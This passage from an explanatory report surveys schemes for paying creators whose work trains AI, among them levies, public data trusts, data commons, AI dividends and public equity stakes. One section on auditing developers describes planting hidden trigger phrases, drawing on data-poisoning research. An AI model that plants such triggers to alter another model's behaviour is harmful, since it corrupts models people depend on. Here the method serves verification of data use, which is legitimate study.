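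How much this loss matters to rightsholders depends on whether they were able to sell licences. The coalition wants governments to let the voluntary market mature, and quotes the Indian technology association Nasscom in support. But Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* notes that even Axel Voss, the European Parliament's rapporteur and a supporter of licensing, acknowledged that market power is unequal and that deals could leave some rightsholders out. Compulsory schemes would take a source of income from large publishers, but most illustrators would lose little because they have never been able to enter the voluntary market.

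Open Future's version could also shrink the public web it is supposed to sustain. Because the scheme excludes paywalled material, a publisher that expects to earn more from a private licence than from the fund has a reason to move its articles behind a paywall.

### The three-step test

International treaties limit how far a country can go in replacing permission with payment. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property allow exceptions to an owner's exclusive rights only if they pass all parts of the *three-step test*:

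1. The exception applies only in certain special cases.
2. It does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, meaning the ways in which owners usually earn money from it.
3. It does not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel applied the test to an American law that let many businesses play broadcast music without paying, and found that the law failed. It covered most of the country's bars and restaurants, so it was not limited to a special case, and songwriters would normally expect to earn money from such places.

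A statutory licence for AI training might fail at the first step, according to Wolters Kluwer, because it would cover almost any work that a developer could put in a dataset. But the licence would have a narrow purpose and few beneficiaries, and the EU's existing exception covers just as many works.

The second step depends on whether licensing for training is now a normal way to earn money from a work. It arguably is for news archives, because developers have already signed deals for them, but it is not for someone's answer to a question about sourdough. A licence limited to works that nobody could realistically license individually would have the best chance of passing, and each new private deal makes a broader licence harder to defend.

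Payment helps most at the third step. The diplomats who drafted the Berne version in 1967 thought, for example, that it might be acceptable for companies to make large numbers of photocopies if they paid the authors fairly. A paid licence should do better on this step than the EU's present exception, which is free. But owners can opt out of the present exception, and a court might decide that a small payment doesn't make up for losing that right.

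The test applies to exceptions to exclusive rights. A levy like Drexl's would not have to pass it if owners kept all their exclusive rights. Mistral's, Senftleben's and Open Future's levies come with permission to train, and that permission would have to pass the test.

A fund that pays only domestic creators may also breach *national treatment*, the duty to treat foreign owners no worse than domestic ones. The Digital Creators Coalition says a fund only for Australians would break Australia's trade agreement with the United States. A government can subsidise its own culture from ordinary taxes, but a domestic-only fund is harder to defend when developers pay into it in exchange for the right to use foreign works. If a European fund had to pay Americans and everyone else whose work is online, the number of claimants could easily rise from one million to ten million, and the €100 payment to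 each would fall to €10.

### Training abroad, selling at home

Copyright law applies country by country. If payment depends on copying works within a country, a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere and bringing in the finished model. Australia's leaked options have this weakness because they offer permission to train in Australia, which a company training elsewhere doesn't need. Information Age reports that OpenAI executive Ann O'Leary said the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia while the copyright barriers remained. Dean Ormston, head of APRA AMCOS, called such conditions an attempt to make governments give up the obligation to pay, "one country at a time".

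The European and British proposals deal with this by charging developers on their sales. Javanshir and colleagues write that Britain cannot control where training happens but can set conditions for access to its market, with fines and exclusion from government contracts for companies that don't comply. A developer could still refuse to sell in a small country, but it is unlikely to leave the EU to avoid a charge of 1.5% of revenue.

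A levy on sales requires deciding what counts as a sale of AI. Suppose a software company sells an office package for €22 a month, adds an AI assistant and raises the price to €30. A 1.5% levy would be 45 cents on the whole price or 12 cents on the increase. If the company cut the price of the package to €15 and listed the assistant as free, it might owe nothing. Open Future would treat some uses as "deemed model access" even when no customer pays for the model separately, but it has not yet worked out a unit for measuring them.

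## Data commons and public data trusts

Open Future would give libraries and similar stewards a share of a levy. Other proposals concern access to data collections. Some would share the data under common rules, and others would have a public body sell access.

### Who controls a collection

Suppose the members of the bread forum own its archive of posts and want to decide who may use it. They could publish it as *open data*, which anyone may download and reuse. They could run it as a *data commons*, which many users may share if they follow common rules, such as crediting the forum and helping to pay for its servers. They could form a *data cooperative*, in which they would own the archive jointly, license it and decide together how to use the fees. Or they could hand it to a *public data trust*, a public body that licenses data on everyone's behalf.

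| | Who controls access | Who may be excluded | Where revenue goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | Nobody, after publication | Nobody | Access brings in none |
| Governed commons | The people who maintain and use it, or a steward | Anyone who refuses the shared rules | Upkeep, sometimes contributors |
| Data cooperative | The members | Buyers who refuse the members' terms | The members, as they decide |
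| Public data trust | Trustees acting for the public | Commercial developers without a licence | A public fund |

People often confuse a commons, which has rules, with a resource that anyone can use without limit. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces this confusion to a 1968 article in which Garrett Hardin predicted that herders would ruin a shared pasture that had no rules. The political economist Elinor Ostrom later documented shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, many of which had lasted for centuries because their users set and enforced limits.

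Copying a dataset does not deplete it, but server capacity and curators' time are limited. According to *Advancing CC Signals* (Harris, 2026), bulk downloading, mostly by commercial AI developers, already places unsustainable demands on institutions that share large collections.

One of Ostrom's principles is that most people affected by the rules can help to change them. A cooperative fits this principle well, although *Terms of Care* (2026) warns that community decision-making suits local settings better than AI systems that operate worldwide. A national trust run by trustees is more like a regulator than a cooperative.

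### A national trust for training data

The most detailed design for a public trust comes from Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. They suggest a national body in a country with a lot of AI development, such as the United States or Britain. It would work in four steps:

1. The trust scrapes the web, documents the results and keeps adding to them. It also collects user data from technology companies, and the examples and ratings that developers pay people to produce.
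2. It licenses this data to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue from the finished models.
3. It checks that each licensed developer has trained on the trust's data and nothing else.
4. It pays the royalties into public funds, for instance one that gives grants to artists.

The reasoning is a version of the commons argument. *Reclaiming the digital commons* (Chan and Bradley, 2023) draws a comparison with Henry George's land tax, which was meant to recover value that the whole community had created. Unlike land, though, web pages need people to keep writing them, and a trust that paid only the general public would do little to encourage those writers.

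### Licensing works that belong to others

Scraping a novel or a drawing doesn't give the trust any right to license it. Chan and colleagues say the trust must obey copyright law, and note that most scraped pages carry no licence, which leaves all rights with the owners. They suggest the trust "could be empowered" to license such pages anyway, which would require legislation.

Without new legislation, the trust has a problem however courts rule on training. If fair use covers a developer's copying, the developer can scrape the web and doesn't need the trust's permission. Otherwise, the developer needs permission that the trust doesn't have and so can't sell. A rule for non-profit collectors would not solve this. A German case that Hollich (2026) lists in *Keeping the Internet Human* established that non-profit research bodies may scrape works to build training datasets, but a commercial developer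 would still need its own right to use them.

The trust would therefore need something like a statutory or extended collective licence, which would raise the same questions about treaties and foreign owners. Chan and colleagues would let users of sites that prohibit scraping opt in, so an illustrator on an art site could join to gain bargaining power.

They also consider making technology companies hand over user data, possibly including data from email services. They think public control would be far better than the private control people accept now. But Google would presumably keep its own copy, so a second organisation would hold the same private messages. An email's recipient may also not want either organisation to have it.

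Chan and Bradley would add data from the BBC and the British Library, which could supply material that developers have never been able to scrape. But a library usually owns only its copy of a book, not the copyright.

### Why a developer would sign

A developer that already has a copy of the web would gain less from joining the trust than a newcomer would. The figures below are invented, with a royalty of 2%:

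| | Large developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €10 billion | €5 million |
| Annual royalty | €200 million | €100,000 |
| Saving on data collection | €20 million | €1 million |
| Reduction in expected damages | €50 million | €50,000 |
| Net gain from signing | Minus €130 million | €950,000 |

So a voluntary trust would attract the customers with the least revenue to share. It would need 2,000 of these start-ups to replace the royalty from the large developer. Chan and colleagues partly accept this, writing that the trust would probably be better at preparing data than "all but the most well-resourced model developers".

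One alternative is a certificate like the Fair Trade label. It would work only if customers' preference for certified AI models brought in enough revenue to cover the developer's extra costs, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is unproven. Their stronger option is a law requiring developers to get the trust's authorisation for commercial training on scraped data.

Such a law would have to cover the copies developers already hold. If it applied only to new scraping, established companies could keep using their old collections for free while newcomers paid. The trust's bargaining power might also decline. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it would be best to start early, before text written by AI models could replace more human work.

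### Checking what a developer used

A developer might sign a licence and then secretly use other data. Chan and colleagues combine three checks.

The first uses hidden signatures. The trust might plant a rare phrase that is always followed by the same made-up name. If the model completes the phrase with that name, the developer almost certainly used the trust's data. The idea comes from research on data poisoning, where altering 0.01% of a set of captioned images made a model give a chosen caption to a chosen picture. But a signature cannot show that the developer used no other data. Chan and colleagues are also unsure whether any method can hide signatures well enough without harming the model.

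The second check, *proof-of-learning*, addresses exclusivity. The developer starts from random weights, saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used between saves. The trust reruns some of these stretches of training to see whether it gets nearly the same weights.

Rerunning all of the training would take as much computation as the original, so the trust has to rerun a sample. If a developer used secret data in 10 out of 1,000 stretches of training, rerunning five at random would have about a 5% chance of catching it. For a 95% chance, the trust would have to rerun about a quarter of the training. Picking the stretches with the largest changes might work better, but Chan and colleagues found no sampling method with a formal guarantee.

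Finally, the trust has to make sure that the model on sale is the one it checked. A cloud company could compare digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights, but this doesn't work for a developer that uses its own computers. Chan and colleagues say the trust can do little if nobody but the developer can see the final weights. Developers also update their models often, so the trust would have to keep checking.

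Taken literally, the exclusivity rule would also stop a developer from buying a newspaper's archive or a cardiologist's explanations directly. Chan and colleagues want commissioned work to go through the trust too, which would give weak sellers more bargaining power but could stop the cardiologist from negotiating alone.

A legislature could avoid most of this by charging every commercial developer a share of revenue, regardless of what data it uses. The trust would then not need to inspect training, but the scheme would be a levy that also provides a data library.

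### Paying into a public fund

The royalties would rise with AI revenue, so the fund would grow if AI replaced more paid work. Chan and Bradley imagine grants like those of an arts council, and a "Digital Commons Dividend" for the wider public and the industries most disrupted. As with Mistral's fund, the illustrator would not be entitled to payment for the heron drawing.

Trustees normally have a duty to act only in the interests of the people they represent. This duty is harder to fulfil when they represent everybody, because illustrators want high royalties while subscribers to AI services want low prices. Chan and colleagues leave the details of governance for later.

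They do discuss the danger that AI companies or the government could influence the trustees. A government might, for example, press the trust to release private data for an intelligence agency's model. They suggest protections such as rules on conflicts of interest and independence like a central bank's. The trust could also keep some royalties to cover its own costs, which would make it less dependent on ministers but give it a reason to favour whatever earns the most AI revenue.

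### The powers it would need

To carry out the full plan, the trust would need legal powers to:

- license works it doesn't own, including foreign ones
- require authorisation for commercial training on web data, including data that developers already hold
- inspect weights and training records while keeping them secret
- obtain data from platforms and public institutions, if participation is compulsory
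- impose penalties on developers that break the rules

In a short version of the proposal for a 2023 workshop, Chan and colleagues say that the legal framework still needs work. The second power would have to cover any model sold in the country, as a levy on sales would.

### Effects on research and the open web

Chan and colleagues reject a general ban on scraping because researchers and archivists depend on it. They would license only commercial AI development and leave search engines alone. Pages would stay open to readers, making their proposal less restrictive than many existing barriers. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) describes two barriers that apply to all automated visitors alike: news publishers' blocks on bots, which interfere with archiving, and the social network X's charges for data access, which have shut out researchers.

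A rule based on purpose could reduce this damage if website owners trusted it enough to remove their blocks. But research and commerce overlap. A company could give scraped data and computing power to a non-profit, which would train a model for the company to sell. Chan and colleagues would catch this by checking any model used commercially. A university that releases a free model might then also have to keep detailed training records, in case a start-up later builds a product on it.

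### A library of books and the HathiTrust precedent

*Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) explores a commons with a narrower purpose, a shared collection of digitised books. It is based on workshops with librarians, lawyers and AI researchers. Google has scanned 40 million books, and the first 25 million cost an estimated $400 million. Few other organisations could afford that, and it would be wasteful for each to scan the same books again.

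Licensing would not solve the problem either. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and often nobody actively manages the rights, so even a well-funded developer may find no one to pay. A collection of only public-domain and openly licensed books would be legally safer, but most of the books would be old.

Tarkowski and colleagues therefore also consider relying on copyright exceptions and letting copyright owners opt out. Most books would remain in the collection because nobody would ask to remove them. Writers might be allowed to opt out even if they had sold their rights, which would help a novelist who disagreed with their publisher. Large commercial users might pay for access or contribute to a fund for writers, while researchers might pay less or nothing.

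The nearest precedent is HathiTrust, a non-profit that American university libraries founded in 2008. Its research centre lets scholars analyse more than 18 million books in over 400 languages, about 58% of them in copyright. Scholars work inside a restricted virtual computer that stops them from exporting the full text of copyrighted books. US courts ruled in 2012 and 2014 that HathiTrust had made fair use of the books, and stressed the importance of its security controls.

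The precedent is hard to apply to AI training. HathiTrust's tools don't allow the processing that training requires, and its contracts with Google restrict what it can do with the scans. A commons that gave full texts to commercial developers would also lack some of the protections that persuaded the courts. Tarkowski and colleagues warn that a mistake could cost billions of dollars in damages.

A court ruling that training is fair use would be a victory for the commons, but it would also limit what the commons could charge, because developers would pay only to avoid scanning the books themselves. Google already has its scans, so it would have little reason to pay.

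### Text that is already free to use

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) avoids these legal risks by using only public-domain and openly licensed text. It contains 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, such as court decisions, research papers, old books, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, which includes Stack Overflow. That is about 4% of the size of the largest known training set, by Trask and Strahm's figure.

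People often post protected works under false open licences, a practice known as licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues excluded several popular sources for this reason. For web pages, they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where everything had a suitable licence. They also left out text written by AI models and works whose licences prohibit commercial use.

They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on the collection. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar computing budgets but used unlicensed text. This shows that developers can build a useful small model without taking protected work, but the same text may not be enough for a leading model in 2026, which has to do far more than the 2023 Llama models could.

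Open licences settle permission but don't provide payment. The Common Pile includes Wikipedia articles because their licence allows it, and the editors who wrote them receive nothing. Models generally can't credit their sources in their answers, even if the training dataset does.

### Creative Commons turns to contracts

Creative Commons first tried to influence AI developers through stated preferences. *Preference Signals for AI Data Use* describes the 2025 version of *CC signals*, which let the steward of a collection ask for credit, financial or practical support, or a contribution to the wider commons. Developers were free to ignore these requests.

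In its *Update on CC Signals* (2026), Creative Commons accepted the criticism that preferences without enforcement would not change who held power. It could not simply add an AI clause to its licences, because they cover only uses that copyright controls. If the law already allows training, a licence condition cannot forbid it. Hollich adds that stricter Creative Commons licences do little to stop AI companies while making works less useful to people.

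CC signals is becoming a standard contract for bulk access, such as dataset downloads. Harris reports that a first public test version is due in early 2027 and that organisations exploring early adoption include the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and the Munch Museum. A contract can impose conditions even where copyright doesn't, but it binds only those who sign, so a developer that finds the same text elsewhere can avoid it.

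Supporters of open access disagree about the change. The online-learning specialist Stephen Downes objects that Creative Commons has moved from opening content to locking it down. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons* reports on a 2023 exercise with the Creative Commons community, in which one group wanted the organisation to focus on its core mission, another wanted it to act as a watchdog, and a third wanted a share of the benefits from commercial models.

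### Mozilla's marketplace and the national libraries

The Mozilla Data Collective lets organisations choose the terms on which they share data. By May 2026, more than 190 organisations were using it to share over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages, including oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon (Mozilla Foundation, 2026). Contributors can share openly, require credit, limit use to research or certain regions, or ask for payment, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) notes that some communities care more about such limits than about money.

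The Mozilla Data Collective began offering paid datasets on 30 July 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Mozilla Data Collective*. It adds a 5% fee to the seller's price, so if an archive charges €1,000 for a dataset, the buyer pays €1,050 and the archive receives the full €1,000. The archive decides whether to share any of that money with the people who told the stories in the dataset. The Collective still depends on the Mozilla Foundation, which has promised up to $10 million and already spent $5 million of it. To earn back that $5 million from its fee, the Collective would need $100 million in sales.

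National libraries mostly offer their data for free. The GovLab's *Data Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 60 data commons from over 20 countries. The National Library of Scotland publishes digital collections in formats suitable for AI training, and the National Library of Norway supplies text for a large Norwegian corpus. Harvard's law library has released nearly a million public-domain books. These collections can help developers serve smaller languages, but they don't provide income for living writers.

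| Project | Size | Main rule | Funding | Payment to contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books Data Commons (proposal) | Not decided | Possible opt-outs and gated access | Possible fees from large users | Possible fund for writers |
| HathiTrust research centre | Over 18 million books | Non-profit research and education | Run by research libraries | None for research use |
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes | Public-domain or openly licensed text | Research project | None |
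| CC signals | A contract, not a dataset | Conditions on bulk access | Grants and donations | Depends on the final terms |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Over 600 datasets | Each supplier chooses | Up to $10 million, plus a 5% fee | Suppliers keep the full price they set |
| Scottish and Norwegian library data | Varies | Mostly open access | National libraries and partners | No payment scheme reported |

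### Free access or a price for large developers

Making a commons free to everyone helps small developers most, because large ones could afford to build their own. But it also gives large developers the data for nothing, and leaves the commons without money for upkeep or for paying contributors.

Suppose a library of scanned books costs €5 million a year to run. One large developer would pay up to €20 million for access, while each of 200 start-ups and research groups would pay up to €20,000.

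| Price | Who gets access | Revenue | Left after upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Everyone | €0 | Minus €5 million |
| €20,000 each | Everyone | €4.02 million | Minus €0.98 million |
| €20 million each | The large developer | €20 million | €15 million |
| €15 million for the large developer, free for others | Everyone | €15 million | €10 million |

The last option, or a similar one that charges a percentage of revenue, seems to solve the problem only if the library can stop the 200 others from passing on the files. If one of them posts a copy online, the large developer can download it for free. The library would therefore have to restrict copying and commercial use, and its data would no longer be open in the way the Common Pile's is.

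The Wikimedia Foundation keeps Wikipedia free for everyone and charges high-volume commercial users for Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that makes the content easier to use at scale. Tarkowski and colleagues mention it as a possible model for books. This approach can help to pay for servers without excluding anyone, but it is unlikely to leave much for writers. A developer won't pay more for the service than it would spend on processing the free copy itself.

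## Data dividends and ownership stakes

Instead of charging for access to data, several proposals go after the money that the finished model earns.

They differ in who gets that money and where it comes from. A *data dividend* for the whole public pays the same amount to the illustrator who drew the heron and to a neighbour who has never put anything online. *Data equity*, a share in a model's profits or ownership for those who supplied its training data, pays only the illustrator. A dividend funded by a fee is paid whether or not the AI company makes a profit, while the value of a share depends on how well the company does. Shareholders may also get a vote.

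### A tenth of a cent per word

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of the state's oil revenue for decades. In *The AI Dividend* (2023), the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security specialist Bruce Schneier proposed something similar for AI:

1. A company with more than $10 million in annual revenue pays a fee whenever its model generates something. For text, the fee starts at $0.001 a word.
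2. The money goes into a fund at the US Commerce Department.
3. Every three months the department pays out the whole fund in equal shares, keeping at most 1% for its costs.

The policy text proposes paying American adults. The essay of the same name on Schneier on Security proposes paying every resident and predicts that each would get a couple of hundred dollars a year. Nobody would have to work out whose writing mattered. The essay also says that paying people by the word would only encourage them to produce drivel, or to have AI produce it for them.

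The fee is large compared with what developers charge for AI output. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, so the fee comes to about $750 per million tokens. A reader who commented on the essay in July 2023 quoted OpenAI's prices at the time, which work out to $2 per million output tokens for a version of GPT-3.5 and $60 for GPT-4. The fee would have been 375 times the first price and more than 12 times the second. If a developer now charged $25 per million tokens, the fee would raise the cost to $775. The essay also predicts that AI will keep getting cheaper, which would make a fixed fee per word larger each year relative to the price.

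Raghavan and Schneier reply that even a fee of 100 times the cost of generating text would be affordable for most uses, because human writing costs so much more. This is true of finished prose, since the fee on a 1,000-word article is only $1. But AI agents generate far more text than anyone reads, and the fee applies when a model first produces the words. Fixing a bug would incur a fee of about $1,500 if the agent generated two million tokens of reasoning and discarded code along the way.

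Paying $200 a year to each of 340 million residents would cost $68 billion. At a fee of a tenth of a cent per word, raising that much would require 68 trillion generated words a year, or about 550 a day for every resident. Americans might generate that many at ordinary prices, but if the fee cut their use to a tenth of that, the payment would fall to $20. A percentage of revenue would work better, because the charge would fall along with the price.

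The plan also gives developers little reason to buy licences. A model is exempt from the fee only if all its data is private and comes from creators who explicitly agreed to AI use, so a developer that licensed 99% of its data would owe as much as one that licensed none.

### Half the stock of the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own part of the companies. His bill, the US Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, dates from June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and similar equipment, advanced robotics, or models whose training used at least 10²⁵ operations. It would work like this:

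1. A company that also does other business has 90 days to separate the AI part.
2. The AI company issues new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury holds half of the total. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million. It pays no cash.
3. A seven-member commission votes the shares and fills as many board seats as they allow. Its board members may put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit.
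4. Each year Congress may spend 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on payments to the public and on needs such as health care and housing.

Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but the bill also taxes later share issues, including shares for employees. Suppose a company has 200 million shares worth $1 each after the initial transfer, half of them in the fund, and wants to raise $20 million. For every share it sells to an investor, it must give another to the fund. It therefore has to sell about 22 million shares at 90 cents instead of 20 million at $1. The value of the original private owners' shares falls from $100 million to $90 million, while the value of the fund's shares rises from $100 million to $110 million. In effect, the fund gains half of any new investment at the private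 owners' expense, so the owners would be reluctant to raise money this way.

The $7 trillion estimate and the payment of "more than $1,000" come from the press release, not the bill. Based on that estimate, payments would exceed $1,000 if Congress spent the whole 5% on them, which would leave nothing for health care or housing. The table assumes a population of 340 million and excludes running costs.

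| | Value of fund | 5% a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the companies, at the estimated value | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| Half of the companies, after share prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| One-twentieth of the companies, at the estimated value | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |

The fund would also need cash. The bill does not require it to sell shares, so its income would come from company dividends unless the commission decided to sell. The companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund's half to bring in $350 billion. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as still struggling for profitability. If the fund instead sold 5% of its shares every year, the public's half would shrink to about 30% of each company within ten years.

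Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses, not the government. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but anyone who had come to rely on the payment would still lose income. Such payments can vary widely. Alaska's dividend, the bill's own example, was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025.

Creators get no separate payment, although the bill says a few "oligarchs" have "essentially stolen the creative work" of writers, artists and others. That accusation treats the work as creators' property, but only the commons argument supports the payment the bill proposes. The same mismatch affects who pays, since a chip maker that never trained a model on anyone's novel would also give up half its stock. Most creators would still do better from $1,000 a year than from the modest levies described earlier, because half the ownership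 of an industry is worth far more than 1.5% of its revenue. But they would get the money whether or not they made anything new, so its main effect on new work would be to give some people a little more time for it.

Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69% supported making AI companies put half their stock into a public fund. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

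### OpenAI's fund and the 5% offer

OpenAI had already suggested a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper of 6 April 2026 (summarised in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). It would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. The paper leaves open who would put in the money and calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

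The most important feature of such a fund is who puts in the money. If the government bought $100 billion of AI shares at the market price, taxpayers would own a new investment, but the AI companies and their shareholders would have given up nothing. The fund would let people share in the growth of companies they had paid to invest in, but it would not pay anyone for training data.

In July 2026 OpenAI went further and was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that all the leading AI companies give the same share. The bottom row of the table is probably too high for that plan, because the $7 trillion estimate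 also includes chips and data centres.

### A regulator that owns shares

A government with a stake in AI companies would profit from businesses that it also has to regulate. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict about the OpenAI talks in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would then want to make sure the companies never fail. Zuckerman suspects that this is part of the attraction for OpenAI and Anthropic, which may want protection from regulation and Chinese competition. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* similarly objects that OpenAI's fund would tie social programmes to the AI industry's success.

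The concern seems justified. By the table's figures, a safety rule that lowered AI share prices by 10% would cost every American about $100 a year, and the rule's opponents would surely cite this loss. A dividend funded by per-word fees has a similar flaw, because it gives people a reason to want more generated text.

As protections, Sanders's bill allows the public's board members to act against a company's financial interests and bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, though Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. Half the votes would also let the public slow a company down without waiting for new legislation. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes partly by arguing that critics overlook their civic benefits. The argument is much weaker for a 5% stake, which would give the government a financial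 interest in AI profits but very little control.

### A tax that developers can reduce

Vincent (2026) proposes taxing the value companies take from the commons, which he says includes Wikipedia, open-source code, public posts and records of what people click on. In 2021, when California's governor was discussing a data dividend, Vincent and his colleagues suggested taxing companies according to how many users they had and spending the money on public goods. Under the new version, the tax authority would presume that a more capable AI system gets a larger share of its earnings from the commons, unless the company shows otherwise.

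In Vincent's example, an AI system earns $10 billion a year and the authority presumes that half of this comes from the commons, so $5 billion is taxable. The company then shows that half of the data behind the system's abilities came from licensed or similarly fair sources, which reduces the taxable amount to $2.5 billion.

To get the reduction, the company would list its datasets and document how it acquired each one and how much it used each in training. It would also run experiments that change or remove a dataset, to show that the licensed data contributed to the system's abilities. Independent auditors would review the evidence under rules set by tax authorities.

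Vincent doesn't propose a tax rate. At 20%, the company in the example would save $500 million a year, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on licences and paperwork. This is an advantage over a flat levy, which gives developers no reason to license public web pages. Some of the new licence money would go to publishers, though, and the tax break would be the same whether or not they passed any on to their novelists.

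The presumption can also be wrong. If two developers train on identical data, the one with better algorithms will pay more tax on its more capable model, although it took no more from anybody. Vincent accepts that capability may eventually stop being a good guide to how much a model depends on data. He also expects developers to try to avoid the tax, so he would give synthetic text the same status as its sources. Another problem is that he describes the $10 billion as rents, which normally means profits above an ordinary return. If tax authorities used that definition, a developer that was still losing money would owe nothing.

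### Anthropic's 2021 memo

A few months after Anthropic's founding in 2021, an internal memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" circulated among its leadership. It became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. RadicalxChange, which Weyl founded, describes the memo in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). The memo proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company, in which the people who supplied the data would hold shares in proportion to their contributions and receive a fraction of the profits. AI companies would grant these shares voluntarily at first, and the practice would later become a norm and finally a legal right.

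RadicalxChange has given conflicting accounts of who wrote the memo. *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity*, its announcement from March 2026, credits the framework to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its later essay says the author is unknown, and that Amodei, the co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones wrote notes in the margins. The later account is more detailed and makes a weaker claim, so it is probably safer to rely on. It is evidence that senior people at Anthropic took the idea seriously, but not that Amodei proposed it. According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has built or publicly proposed such a scheme.

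Most people's shares would be small. Suppose a model makes a profit of €500 million a year, contributors own 10% of it, and books account for a tenth of the contributors' shares. If 200,000 books divide that €5 million equally, each earns €25 a year. Matching the $2,500 that HarperCollins authors receive would take about a century, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then. If the profit were €50 billion, each book would earn €2,500 every year. The value of a stake therefore depends on AI's success, and while some authors would gladly take that risk, others could not afford it.

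A developer could also easily make a stake in one model worthless. It could charge the company that owns the model so much for computing and engineers that the company never made a profit, or move customers to a newer model in which the old contributors held no stake. A share of revenue, or shares in the developer itself, would be harder to devalue.

### Why one company can't easily pay alone

Suppose two developers train on the same free data, and each has revenue of €1 billion and costs of €900 million. If one gives contributors 5% of its revenue, its profit falls from €100 million to €50 million. It gains nothing in return, while its rival can spend the extra €50 million on chips or lower prices. If the law made both pay, each could raise prices by about 5% without losing customers to the other.

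The March announcement quotes Amodei making much the same point in 2021. He worried that "collective action problems or blunt government action" might keep the problem from resolving itself. RadicalxChange concludes that the market cannot produce data equity on its own.

That conclusion is too strong for work that doesn't exist yet. A developer that offered cardiologists a stake on top of their hourly rate might attract better cardiologists than its rivals do, just as start-ups use shares to attract engineers. Being the only developer that pays is a disadvantage mainly when competitors can get the same material for free.

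### Contributors in other countries

The AI Dividend would pay only Americans, although developers train on work from all over the world. Raghavan and Schneier answer that American data is the most valuable for models used in America, and that other countries can charge a similar fee. The first claim is doubtful, because a British novel or a piece of Indian code is likely to be about as useful to an American customer as a local one. The second is more persuasive, because any country can charge for AI use within its borders. But payments would then depend on how much people use AI rather than how much they contributed to it. If people in a poorer country each generate 20,000 words a year with AI, they would each get $20, however much their writers added to the model.

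Other countries would find Sanders's plan harder to copy, because a government can rarely make a foreign company issue half its shares to the state. They would first need AI companies of their own. The British MP Liam Byrne wants a national fund that would help build the technology as well as share the wealth from it (Byrne, *A Piece of the Machine*, 2026). RadicalxChange thinks public ownership has the best chance in mid-sized countries with state-funded AI programmes, where taxpayers are already the investors.

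Vincent would prefer a single global fund, since the commons crosses borders, but thinks it more realistic for national funds to pass on part of their revenue under treaties. Data equity could in principle avoid the problem, because a company can issue shares to a contributor anywhere. The company would still need to find that person and confirm what they contributed.

### Stakes that people can sell

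Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, suggests giving American adults individual accounts that hold technology shares. This would keep the shares out of politicians' control and give each person something of their own. But if people can sell their shares, many may sell too early. Someone behind on rent might take $200 today for a stake that would have paid $1,000 over ten years.

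Russia privatised its state companies in the 1990s partly by distributing shares to citizens. RadicalxChange writes that well-connected buyers bought up the shares cheaply within weeks, which led to an oligarchy. AI shares would be harder to buy cheaply in a country with working stock exchanges, because owners could look up the price. The comparison with Russia fits data equity better, since shares in a single model might have no public price and a forum user would have no idea what they were worth.

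A law could let people keep the income from their shares but forbid them to sell, or a collective fund could hold all the shares, as under Sanders's bill. A collective fund protects people from a bad sale, but it also stops them from cashing out if they want the money now, and it gives politicians and companies one large fund to fight over. RadicalxChange favours collective ownership, although participants at the event behind its essay worried that collective bodies become less trustworthy as they grow.

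### A model for sale at its owner's price

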